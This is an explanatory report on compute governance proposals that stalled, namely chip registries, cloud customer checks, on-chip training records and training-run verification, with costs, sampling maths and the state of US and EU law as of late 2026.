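# Compute governance proposals that stalled: on-chip controls, chip registries, cloud customer checks and training-run verification

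## What the early proposals asked for and which parts became law

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through computing power, or "compute", which developers need in large amounts to train and run AI models. As of 6 December 2026, the United States controls exports of the most powerful AI chips, and the European Union places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Most of what researchers proposed from 2023 on has not become law: controls built into chips, registries of chip owners, a US requirement that cloud companies identify their customers, and international monitoring of training. Checks on where exported chips end up are close to becoming law, because congressional leaders have agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual US defence bill, Faisal (2026) reported on 4 December in *US Congress Moves to Ban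 Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

### Why chips looked governable

Developers build an AI model from data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms can be copied, but compute comes from machines that somebody has to manufacture, ship, house and power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) used this difference to make the fullest early case for regulation. Its 19 authors came from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities. The paper named four useful properties of compute: outsiders can detect it, sellers can withhold it, anyone can count it, and very few firms produce it.

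Detection looked feasible because training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a data centre, a building with heavy power and cooling equipment. Engineers count the chips' work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. A training run, the computation that produces a model, can take 10^25 FLOP or more. Nvidia's H100, the usual example of a processor built for AI work in data centres, performs roughly 10^15 FLOP a second. At full speed, one H100 would need over 300 years for a 10^25 FLOP run, and 10,000 would need about 12 days, or around a month at the speeds real training reaches. The developer also has to link the chips with fast cables. Such an installation is hard to hide, although the evidence from outside is coarse. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that power use alone cannot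 distinguish AI training from a climate simulation.

The supply chain is also concentrated. US companies, mainly Nvidia and AMD, design the chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them, and US, Japanese and Dutch firms build the manufacturing equipment (Khawam 2026, *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*). A government with influence over a few firms can therefore affect buyers everywhere. Ansari argues that this opportunity is shrinking, because it depends on production staying concentrated until engineers have developed the controls.

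Sastry and colleagues grouped the possible uses of compute policy into visibility, allocation and enforcement. Visibility means that a government knows who is training what, for example from reports by developers and cloud companies or from an international chip registry. Allocation means influencing who gets compute and for which purposes. A government might subsidise beneficial research, or several countries might pool their chips in a joint project. Enforcement means using the hardware to stop forbidden work. The paper's examples included limits on the links between chips, remote controls on the hardware, and a requirement that several parties approve a risky training run. The proposals that later stalled fall mostly under visibility and enforcement.

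The paper did not endorse the measures it listed, and its authors disagreed about which of them, if any, were desirable. They wrote that some were already being piloted while others still needed fundamental research. They also described how the whole approach could fail. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less compute, some dangerous models are small and specialised, and strict controls give buyers a reason to evade them or develop their own chips. Monitoring could also expose personal data and trade secrets, which was part of the reason the authors wanted small-scale computing exempted.

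### How a chip can prove something to an outsider

Many developers rent chips by the hour from a cloud company and use them over the internet, so the developer can be in one country and the chips in another. A rule about shipping chips does not cover this remote use.

A chip's owner controls the building, the power supply and most of the software, and any message from the chip to a regulator passes through the owner's systems. Several proposals therefore use tools from ordinary computer security.

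A cryptographic hash is a short, fixed-length string that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one bit gives a completely different one, and nobody has a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A developer can give an inspector a model's hash while keeping the model secret. If the inspector later sees the model, they can recompute the hash to check that the file has not changed.

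A signed message shows who sent it. The manufacturer stores a secret number, the private key, inside the chip and publishes a matching public key. The chip combines its message with the private key to produce a signature. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, but forging one requires the private key. An owner could record an old message and resend it, so the checker sends a new random number that the chip must include in its reply.

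Attestation combines these pieces. The chip computes a hash of its firmware, the low-level software that starts the device and controls its basic functions. It then signs the hash together with its identity and the checker's random number. The checker compares the hash with those of approved firmware versions. Designers can keep the private key and the signing code in a secure enclave, a part of the processor that the owner's other software cannot read or change.

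All of these protections can be broken. An owner with a good laboratory might extract the private key, and a bug in approved firmware might let an attacker run other code while the hash still appears correct. Ansari thinks perfect protection is the wrong standard and proposes hardware that reveals tampering, by analogy with how the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies nuclear commitments.

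### What became law

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and revised the restrictions in October 2023. The rules cover chips above set performance limits and the equipment used to make them. Nvidia responded by designing the H20, a chip for China meant to fall below the limits. According to Khawam, the Trump administration announced a ban on the H20 in April 2025 and reversed it within months. In January 2026 it opened case-by-case licensing for the far more powerful H200.

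Export controls of this kind take effect at the point of sale. Ansari observes that to work afterwards, they need somebody who can confirm who is using a chip, notice when it moves on through a third country, and keep barred companies from renting the same compute from a cloud provider. The controls don't provide for any of this. The second of these gaps is diversion, the movement of an exported chip to a buyer or country not authorised to have it. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes smuggling on a scale that undermines the controls. Faisal reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

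BIS partly closed the cloud gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. A company now needs a licence to export advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to firms headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. That is roughly 760 H100s at their rated speed, a small cluster by current standards. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting round the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. The rule also removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme of January 2025 that the Trump administration had already declined to enforce, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim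 Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data-centre operators now have a strong reason to find out who owns their larger customers, but the rule falls well short of a general duty to identify everyone who rents compute.

Compute thresholds became law in the European Union. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and the developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. It also required reports on computing clusters with fast internal networks that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of that size, running at full speed, would pass the EU threshold in about 28 hours. President Trump revoked the order in January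 2025.

Compute thresholds rely on figures that developers report. Ansari compared the EU, the US and the UK and found that none of them had an independent technical way to check those figures or detect an undisclosed training run. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated quickly, because the compute used for leading models has doubled about every six months and more models exceed the threshold each year.

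### What did not

The other proposals were mostly attempts to supply the missing checks:

- Training records kept on chips: each chip would save hashes of the model at intervals, so that an inspector could later test the developer's account of the training run.
- Chip registries: an authority would record who holds each AI chip and where, update the entry when the chip changes hands, and inspect a sample of sites.
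- Know-your-customer rules (KYC): cloud companies would have to establish who their customers are, much as banks do.
- Training reports: developers would tell the government regularly about very large training runs and the clusters they use.
- Usage limits built into chips: a chip would stop or slow down once its licence expired or it had used up an allowance of operations.
- Location verification: in the most technical version, a chip answers a signal from a server at a known place, and the delay puts a limit on how far away it can be. Site visits and company statements are cheaper substitutes.
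- International monitoring: states would check one another's large training runs under a treaty, perhaps through a body modelled on the IAEA.

A stalled proposal is one that a government or legislator formally put forward but did not complete. A withdrawn measure is one that a government issued and then cancelled, such as the AI Diffusion Rule. "Unadopted" covers both, along with ideas that no government took up.

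### Four explanations and what would count for each

Industry resistance explains a failure if companies opposed a measure and their opposition changed the outcome. A hostile comment letter is weak evidence of this, since companies oppose most regulations, including ones that pass. Much better evidence is a measure that was advancing until lobbying led legislators to drop it. The GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve domestic customers before exporting to China, is close to such a case. It passed the Senate in 2025, and negotiators then dropped it from the final defence bill after lobbying by Nvidia and the White House, Khawam writes. Nvidia's own influence is still somewhat unclear, because the administration was moving towards selling more chips to China, and the company might have had much less success against a White House that wanted the bill.

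Technical immaturity means that nobody could have built the mechanism to an adequate standard in the time available. Missing prototypes and failed tests are evidence of it. Ansari rates 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale: currently deployable, near-term, "requires R&D" and speculative. Customer checks by cloud companies are rated "near-term", meaning they need engineering but no fundamental research, while counting operations inside the chip is rated "requires R&D". Based on these ratings, immaturity could plausibly explain why usage limits stalled, but it explains much less of what happened to customer checks.

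Companies' statements about feasibility should be discounted somewhat. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the location checks in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for confirmation, so the claim rests on the recollection of one supporter of the bill. If Foster is right, the objection that the technology was immature came at least partly from industry resistance to the checks.

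A design flaw is a reason why a measure would miss its aim even if engineers could build it and legislators wanted it. It could be an easy way around the rule or a side effect bad enough to outweigh the benefit. An obvious candidate in KYC is that a customer whom one cloud company turns away can split the work among several others or go abroad. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points to another in the March 2026 text of that bill, which lists "periodic" audits as one acceptable check. An owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move the evidence first. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but the objection doesn't depend on it. Since many flawed rules pass, a flaw explains why a proposal stalled only if the people deciding on it knew of the flaw and acted on it.

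Lack of political demand is the hardest of the four to document, because indifference leaves few records. The signs would be a proposal with no sponsor or budget, or a draft rule that an agency lets lapse with little resistance. A sudden revival is also evidence if the politics changed and the engineering did not. On 12 November 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that consensus was growing in Congress for limits on chip exports to China, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). The push followed allegations involving Jensen Huang and Alice Huang, a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. Three weeks later, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed the chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Three weeks is far too short for location-check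 technology to have matured.

That makes demand look decisive for location verification, but industry's public position may also have shifted. At the hearing on 3 December, Senator Jim Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his earlier bill and was "now" saying it supported the bill. Huang did not recall the comment. A company that expects to lose has less reason to keep fighting, so stronger demand may have weakened industry's resistance in late 2026.

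## 2023: checking training runs from records kept on chips

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard University, proposed a way for governments to find out what AI chips are used to train, which they can't learn just from knowing where the chips are. The title refers to Chinchilla, a 2022 language model. The scheme is meant for governments that want to enforce rules on large training runs at home or check one another's compliance abroad. It assumes that a developer is willing to break a rule, but only if it can still appear to obey. No government has adopted the scheme. Shavit presented it as a high-level design with a list of open problems, rather than as ready for use, and researchers have worked on those problems since.

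### What the chip, the developer and the inspector do

A language model consists of billions of numbers called weights, which training adjusts slightly at each step. A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so the developer spreads the weights over many chips. At any moment during training, each chip therefore holds a piece of the latest version of the model. Shavit's scheme turns these pieces into evidence:

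1. At random moments, about once in ten days in his example, the chip's firmware pauses the computation and copies the piece to storage that the developer controls. It also computes a hash of the copy. It either keeps this hash on the chip or signs it and sends it to a server that the inspector trusts. The random timing stops the developer from swapping in harmless weights just before a snapshot.
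2. The developer keeps a "training transcript" of every run: the data in order, the code and settings, the random seed, and full copies of the weights (checkpoints) saved along the way.
3. The developer reports the hashes from its chips, together with hashes of the transcripts that explain them.
4. The inspector picks chips at random from a list of everything the developer owns, and examines them on site or at a neutral place. The inspector checks the serial number, reads the logged hashes and looks for signs of tampering.
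5. To test a transcript, the inspector re-runs short segments of the training. Each re-run starts from one checkpoint and uses the recorded data, and the result should match the next checkpoint and the chip's snapshot.
6. If the transcript holds up, the inspector tests whether the run it describes obeyed the rules.

Steps 5 and 6 involve the developer's most valuable secrets, so Shavit proposed a small "trusted cluster" that both sides vet and that has no outside connection. The developer loads the data and weights there, the cluster confirms that they match the hashes reported earlier, and the inspector learns only whether the tests passed. The cluster needs chips similar to those in the original run, and he expected it to be quite hard to maintain.

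Access to the whole recipe would allow much more detailed rules than the EU's compute threshold. A rule could limit total compute, ban certain training data such as code for cyberattacks, or cap the final model's score on a test of dangerous abilities. It could also combine these limits, for example by requiring a developer who trains a model heavily on writing code to stop once the model reaches a certain score.

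The scheme depends on chips that run only firmware signed by the manufacturer and can prove by attestation that they are running the version that takes snapshots. Nvidia had already used a similar firmware lock to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards. An owner with unlimited physical access could still defeat these protections, so Shavit relied on inspectors to notice the damage that most physical attacks leave on a chip.

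The inspector also needs a complete list of chips and their owners, because a chip missing from the list cannot be selected. Hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use by 2023, many without the necessary security features.

AI chips also run climate models and other scientific programs, which the firmware cannot easily distinguish from AI training. Until it can, the inspector has to exempt some chips. Shavit conceded that the guarantee would then cover only the chips that the developer lets the inspector monitor. This is a large concession, because a developer with something to hide would presumably use the exempt chips. He answered that governments could press developers to enrol a growing share of their chips.

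### How many chips to inspect

Suppose that a share f of the listed chips took part in an undeclared run. A randomly chosen chip has a chance of 1 − f of being uninvolved, and n such chips are all uninvolved with a chance of about (1 − f)^n. The chance of finding at least one involved chip is therefore

P(detection) = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If the run used 1% of the chips and the inspector wants a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, n must be at least ln(0.05)/ln(0.99), or about 298.1, so the inspector must check 299 chips. That number is almost the same whether the developer owns 30,000 chips or three million, as long as the run used 1% of them. If the run used 0.1% of the chips, the inspector must check 2,995.

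Shavit's formula accounts for the chance that a chip used in the run holds no snapshot of it. If chips save one snapshot every ten days on average, a chip that spent 30 days on the run has a 95% chance of holding at least one, and the number of inspections rises from 299 to 314. A developer gains little by using fewer chips for longer, because each chip is then exposed to more rounds of inspection and the chance of detection falls by less than 5%. Spreading the same work over more chips makes detection more likely.

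Inspecting chips is practical only for catching very large runs. For an owner of 100,000 H100s, Shavit calculated that 60 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP within a month of its end. Catching a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would take about 24,000. He also estimated that catching any run of 10^25 FLOP worldwide would take 232,000 inspections a year, assuming ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. That would be work for about 232 people, compared with the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. The estimate covers handling the chips but not the computing needed to re-run training.

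### Can a developer fake the transcript?

Finding a snapshot is useful only if the developer can't invent an innocent history for it. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues had proposed a method for related purposes, to let the owner of a stolen model prove who trained it and let a company that outsources training check the work. The trainer logs checkpoints and the order of the data, and a verifier re-runs selected steps and accepts results that are close enough to the logged checkpoints. They argued that constructing a false history backwards from the finished weights takes at least as much work as honest training.

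Other researchers soon forged records that passed the original checks. Some exploited the trainer's freedom to choose the starting weights, and others exploited the freedom to choose or reorder the data. Even without these flaws, the guarantee would be too weak for Shavit's purpose, because Jia and colleagues assumed that a forger wants to use less compute than the real trainer did. A government hiding a forbidden run might willingly use twice as much, and it has the true record to work from. Shavit defined this harder problem but did not solve it.

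*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a method that greatly limits how a developer can forge a training record. The method hashes the entire dataset and derives a random seed from the hash. The seed sets both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single bit of the data changes the whole order, so the developer can't arrange examples to push the weights towards a chosen result.

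They also found that, for a while, a model does better on examples it has just seen in training than on similar examples it hasn't. An inspector can look for this effect in every checkpoint without re-running any training. Choi and colleagues tried it on GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens (short pieces of text). The test exposed a record spliced together from two different runs, as well as checkpoints they had made by averaging others. It couldn't reveal undeclared extra data, because the inspector doesn't know which examples to test for. But the extra data caused unusually large jumps in the weights, and re-running the suspicious segments confirmed the cheating. Checking 1% of the data took 1.3% of the original training compute, not counting the re-runs.

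Choi and colleagues called their tests heuristics and did not claim to have proved them secure. The tests would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments. That may be enough to do harm, since a developer can plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input) with only a few examples. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the RAND research institute, considered developers who cheat through the training code as well as the data. They suggested further restrictions, such as requiring the code to have the standard structure of a training program and limiting the spare compute available for forgery. They still thought somebody could find new attacks, and noted that experimental testing had been limited.

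This uncertainty matters more than the sampling. If an inspector has a 95% chance of finding a chip involved in the run, but the developer has a 50% chance of passing off a false transcript for it, the overall chance of detection is below 48%. Researchers can calculate the chance of finding a chip exactly, but nobody has a good estimate of the chance that a false transcript would pass.

### Why re-running gives different numbers

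Rerunning even an honest developer's training may not give exactly the same result. Chips store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a 16-bit format whose largest value is 65,504. Adding 65,504 and −65,504 and then 1 gives 1. Adding −65,504 and 1 first gives −65,503, which the format can't represent and rounds to −65,504, so adding 65,504 then gives 0.

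AI chips add thousands of numbers in parallel, and different chip models group them differently. Badash and colleagues ran the same short multiplication on two Nvidia chips and got 0 on the L40S and 0.0020 on the A100. These differences build up over a long run, so two runs of the same training end with different weights even when nobody has cheated.

An inspector can accept results that nearly match, but a cheat can then hide small changes within the tolerance. *TAO* (2025) describes a stricter version, with a separate error limit for each operation in the model. The alternative is to make the results match exactly. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between deterministic and reproducible computation, which people often confuse. A deterministic computation gives the same result every time on the same machine, and most AI software offers a setting for this. A reproducible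 one gives the same result on different kinds of machine, which is much harder to achieve.

Much of the apparent randomness has fixed causes. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) examined inference, the running of finished models. Repeated runs on Nvidia chips matched in every bit when the chip model, software versions, number format, batch size and division of work among chips stayed the same. The only true randomness came from "atomic" additions, in which parallel parts of a program add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Cankaya then wrote a program that simulates the chips' arithmetic on an ordinary processor. In one test it predicted 71 million intermediate values of a language model without error.

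Training is harder to repeat because it includes a backward pass, which calculates how to change each weight and often uses atomic additions. Programmers can replace these with deterministic versions, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek already prefers to do so. Badash and colleagues have also used an ordinary processor to exactly reproduce the results of matrix multiplication, the main operation in both training and inference, on three generations of Nvidia chips. Non-determinism therefore now looks much more like an engineering problem than a fundamental obstacle.

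### What exact or private checks cost

Shavit expected developers to tolerate a 1% overhead far more readily than 20%, but full reproducibility can add much more. *Verde* (2025) introduced a software library that performs additions in the same order on all hardware, and a model with about a billion weights took around 60% longer to train with it on an A100. The checking scheme built on the library at least doubles the total work, because two or more companies run the same job, and an arbiter settles any disagreement.

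The company Gensyn used the library for Open-1B, a model with 1.6 billion weights that Donaghy and colleagues released in September 2026. Anyone can re-run any step of its training on an Nvidia card, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer and compare the result bit for bit. One machine can't feasibly repeat the whole run, so volunteers are meant to divide the steps among themselves. The core matrix operations ran several times slower than usual. Gensyn also published all the data and intermediate checkpoints, which a company with trade secrets would be unlikely to do.

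*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) covers a smaller job, in which a customer pays a provider to fine-tune an existing model. The provider must commit to hashes of every step before it learns which steps the auditor will check. In separate tests, Xia and colleagues reproduced 2,100 steps exactly on models with 7 to 14 billion weights.

They also calculated that random checks often miss rare cheating. With ten checks in a run of 200 steps, the auditor has a 5% chance of hitting a single bad step, and a 41% chance of hitting at least one if ten steps are bad. To improve the odds, they directed more of the checks towards steps with unusual measurements. This cut the median audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests where the provider had changed the size of the updates. When the provider skipped updates, few of the bad steps looked unusual, and in one such test the audit took 38% longer than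 with random checks. In all these tests they chose the number of checks knowing which steps were bad, so the savings in practice are uncertain. The auditor also has to see the model and the data.

Zero-knowledge proofs could remove that last requirement, and perhaps the trusted cluster too. They let a developer prove that it did a computation correctly without revealing the inputs. Shavit rejected them in 2023 as far too slow for large training runs, and they still are for complete training histories. The prover in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) needed about 17 seconds for each fine-tuning step on 2,048 tokens, although checking a step's proof took only 8 milliseconds on a laptop. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, but the GPT-2 run by Choi and colleagues had 18,000 steps of 491,520 tokens each. At the same speed per token, proving that run would take more than two years on the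 same equipment.

Much faster proofs exist for narrower claims. With synthetic inputs, the method in *zkLLMPoT* (2026) took 41 to 59 seconds for models with around a billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. It proves a property of the finished model, but not how the developer trained it.

None of these methods finds a run that the developer never declared. Shavit relied on snapshots and inspections for that, but a power meter might detect some of these runs without any change to the chips. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the regular rhythm that appears when thousands of chips complete each training step together. In simulations, their method found at least 96% of the training runs disguised as inference, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. They tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm, and only extreme variation in the amount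 of work per step succeeded. Even then, a full day of readings was enough to detect at least 87% of the runs, and in small-scale tests this kind of training needed 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same quality. The results are promising, but they come from simulated data centres and compare training with inference, so Ansari's doubt about scientific computing remains.

### Training no longer means one long run

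In 2023 most of the compute for a leading model went into pre-training, a single long run in which the model learns to predict text from a fixed dataset. Developers now follow pre-training with large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers or actions, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

Snapshots work just as well for reinforcement learning, since the chips still hold the weights. The transcript is harder to check, because the safeguard of Choi and colleagues derives the order of the data from the complete dataset, and in reinforcement learning most of the data doesn't exist when the run begins. They acknowledged this limit, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists it among the gaps in the method. They also suggested a variant for data that arrives in large batches, with a new seed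 for each batch. It helps less when the developer's own model writes the data, because the developer could rig what the model produces. Baker and colleagues think an inspector might be able to check for such rigging, but they present this as a research problem.

The setup is also more complicated because developers often generate the answers and update the weights on separate systems, according to *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026). The two systems' copies of the model don't agree exactly. In a test on a model with 753 billion weights, *MOLT* (2026) reports average gaps of 0.0003 to 0.0012 between the log-probabilities the two copies gave to the same tokens. That is close enough for training, but an inspector who wants an exact match would have to re-run the generation and the updates separately, and check the scoring as well. Cankaya's method covers the generation, at least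 in principle. Donaghy and colleagues and Xia and colleagues have re-run updates exactly, but only for training on fixed data.

Distributed training mainly complicates the sampling of chips. Shavit's scheme still works when a developer splits a run among several data centres, provided that all the chips are on the list. A run split among several owners is harder to detect. If a firm uses 1,000 of its 10,000 chips for a run, 29 inspections give a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If ten such firms contribute 100 chips each, the share at each firm drops to 1%, and the inspector needs 299 inspections for the same chance, whether at one firm or across all ten. For this reason Shavit suggested treating all the world's chips as one pool, which requires international cooperation.

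The scheme leaves out gaming chips, which would be a bigger gap. In 2023 their slow connections made them a poor choice for large runs. An H100 could exchange 900 gigabytes a second with its neighbours, compared with 64 for Nvidia's best gaming card. If developers learn to train well over slow connections, inspectors would have to look for data centres or fast network switches instead of listed chips. Power monitoring might also suffer, because Kimpson and colleagues' method depends on chips working in step.

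The growth of inference is probably the most serious problem for a rule about training compute. A developer can improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer on each question, which adds nothing to the training total. Inference also uses a lot of compute. Cankaya estimates that OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, handles traffic that takes up to 4 × 10^23 FLOP a day. At that rate, the traffic would use as much compute in 25 days as a training run at the EU's threshold.

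A model's weights stay the same during inference, so a snapshot can identify the model but not what people used it for or how much. Inspectors would need records of the requests and answers instead. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes hashing and timestamping all traffic into and out of a cluster, so that an inspector can later match it to the work the operator declared. The sampling formula then applies to answers instead of chips. Cankaya calculates that re-running 3,200 answers gives a 96% chance of catching an operator who misreports one in a thousand, using about a hundred-thousandth of OpenRouter's daily compute.

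## 2023 to 2024: registries of chip owners and spot inspections

Under Shavit's proposal, inspectors would pick chips at random from a complete list of AI chips and their owners, but nobody keeps such a list. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart wrote that millions of AI chips already existed and that they knew of no central tracking. A chip registry would supply the list, and it needs far less new technology than training records kept on chips. Scher and Thiergart estimated that governments could set up a registry of owners and locations in under a year, and Ansari rates registries as near-term, but no government has adopted one.

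### From the factory to the scrapheap

A registry needs to record each chip's owner, site and past transfers, and to identify the chip by either a serial number marked on it or the private key it uses for attestation. A serial number is easy to read but also fairly easy to copy onto another chip. A private key is much harder to copy. Nvidia's H100 has one, although Scher and Thiergart thought it unclear how well the chip protects it.

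In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge described a registry that would follow each chip from fabrication to destruction. Producers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer. Belfield thought the registry could start, at a minimum, with reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Those reports would cover many chips with little paperwork, but they would probably miss much of the trade in which diversion happens, because smugglers are more likely to buy from a small reseller than from a company like Microsoft.

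Proposed chip registries differ in which chips they cover and who reads them. A US export registry would list only chips that leave the country under US export rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would keep it and use it to look for diversion.

A domestic register of large clusters would list installations instead of single chips. It would show a government who within its borders could carry out a very large training run, but not where a chip goes after it leaves an installation. Executive Order 14110 came close to creating such a register through the reports on clusters it required until January 2025. Belfield suggested adding anonymised usage reports and audits of the largest data centres.

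An international register would let governments check one another. In Scher and Thiergart's version, each country declares its data centres and counts the AI chips in them, and foreign inspectors visit to find a random sample of those chips. Cameras could monitor the chips between visits. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a central registry that also stores each chip's declared purpose, with certified outside auditors to check it. It warns that such systems risk becoming "symbolic rather than operational" without regular checks. Ansari mentions a proposal to keep the entries on a blockchain, a shared database that no single member can secretly rewrite. This wouldn't stop an owner from making a false report.

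### Fist and Grunewald's plan for random inspections

The most detailed plan for a US exporters' record is *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*, a 2023 paper by Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They wrote that BIS had no reliable way of knowing where exported chips were supposed to be. They proposed that BIS pilot a registry through a licence with a "presumption of approval", which it would normally grant as long as the exporter supplied the data. BIS already had a similar reporting rule for some high-performance computers. Under the full programme, owners would also report any chip they resold, lost or destroyed.

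Every two weeks, BIS would draw chip numbers at random from the registry. The owners would have to mail those chips at short notice to one of 30 US Commercial Service offices around the world. Staff there would check each chip's identifier, look for tampering and use the parcel's receipts to confirm where the chip came from, then return it within a day or two. The deadline is meant to be too short for an owner to bring a chip back from China unnoticed. If a chip failed to arrive or failed the inspection, BIS could investigate its present and past owners, visit the site, or issue a temporary order to stop the owner from buying more.

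Fist and Grunewald wanted a 90% chance of detecting, within any six-month period, that smugglers had taken 10,000 chips or more, about the number they thought a large AI cluster would need. They put the stock of exported controlled chips at one million, so the sampling formula gives about 230 inspections per half-year, or 460 a year, which they rounded up to 500. With ten million exported chips, BIS would need about 5,000 inspections a year, because 10,000 chips would be a smaller share of the total.

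The programme would cost $10.9 million a year with 500 inspections and $11.8 million with 5,000, or around 5% of BIS's 2023 budget. The fixed costs would be $9.9 million a year for 33 staff and about $0.9 million for equipment and a reserve of 100 spare chips. Each inspection would add only about $200. A pilot that used BIS's existing inspectors might cost less than $1 million.

Removing a chip for inspection should cause little disruption, because data centres regularly replace broken chips. Fist and Grunewald estimated that about 5% of AI chips fail each year. At that rate, a data centre would replace about 100 of every 2,000 chips each year, and BIS would ask for one.

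At the same 5% failure rate, a stock of a million chips would have 50,000 failures a year, five times the number of smuggled chips that the inspections are meant to detect. A smuggler could report diverted chips as scrapped. The plan asks owners to report destroyed and lost chips but doesn't ask for proof, so BIS would probably have to demand the failed chips themselves. A suggested exemption for purchases of eight chips or fewer might leave another gap. Collecting 10,000 chips that way would take 1,250 purchases, which is laborious but perhaps feasible for a large network of front companies. Fist and Grunewald would keep the exemption only while small purchases remained a small part of the market.

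### What BIS does now

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relies on end-use checks, in which an official visits a foreign buyer to confirm that the company is genuine and is using the goods as it said it would. The BIS *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 lists 1,840 checks in 73 countries, all but 54 of them after shipment. Fist and Grunewald gave a much lower figure, about 1,000, for 2021. But the checks cover every kind of export that BIS controls, not just AI chips.

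Export control officers stationed abroad made about 88% of the 2025 checks. Only 12 of these officers were in place in June 2025, according to Axios (2025), which works out at roughly 135 checks each. By July 2026 BIS had 25 enforcement officials overseas, as its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026). Kessler asked for money to raise that number to 65 and expand the whole enforcement unit from 299 positions to 669. The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2026) had approved a bill in April to station more officers abroad.

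One visit can cover thousands of chips, so 1,840 visits aren't necessarily a weaker check than 5,000 posted chips. A more important difference is how BIS chooses what to inspect. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) examined checks from fiscal years 2022 and 2023, with a focus on goods that might reach Russia or Belarus. Eight specialists selected the shipments from millions of records, mostly with manual searches and spreadsheets. One looked back 12 months and another up to five years, and none carried out a risk assessment. The auditors calculated that the checks reached less than 1% of exported items each year. BIS objected to the comparison because most US exports are outside its authority or pose little risk.

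The auditors also asked BIS to work out how many high-risk shipments it needs to check. BIS refused, arguing that an arbitrary target would push staff to meet the number at the expense of thorough reviews. Fist and Grunewald's method avoids an arbitrary target for AI chips by basing it on the amount of smuggling BIS wants to be able to detect, but it needs a registry to draw the sample from.

Targeted visits probably catch more offenders per check than random inspections would. Of the 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus, nearly 20% ended with an unfavourable rating or with the officer unable to verify the buyer. But random inspections could show whether large-scale smuggling was happening at all, which BIS can't infer from buyers it picked because they looked suspicious. Fist and Grunewald allowed for both, with more inspections for risky buyers and fewer for trusted cloud companies.

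### Objections and replies

A new registry would miss the chips already sold. Scher and Thiergart replied that only a few companies produce AI chips, which should help governments locate a significant fraction of the sold chips, given strong laws and political will. Belfield pointed out that chips become outdated within a few years, so the unregistered ones would gradually matter less. Both replies are fairly convincing for export controls, which can work even if some chips escape them. They are weaker for a treaty on training runs, because a government planning a secret run would use its unregistered chips.

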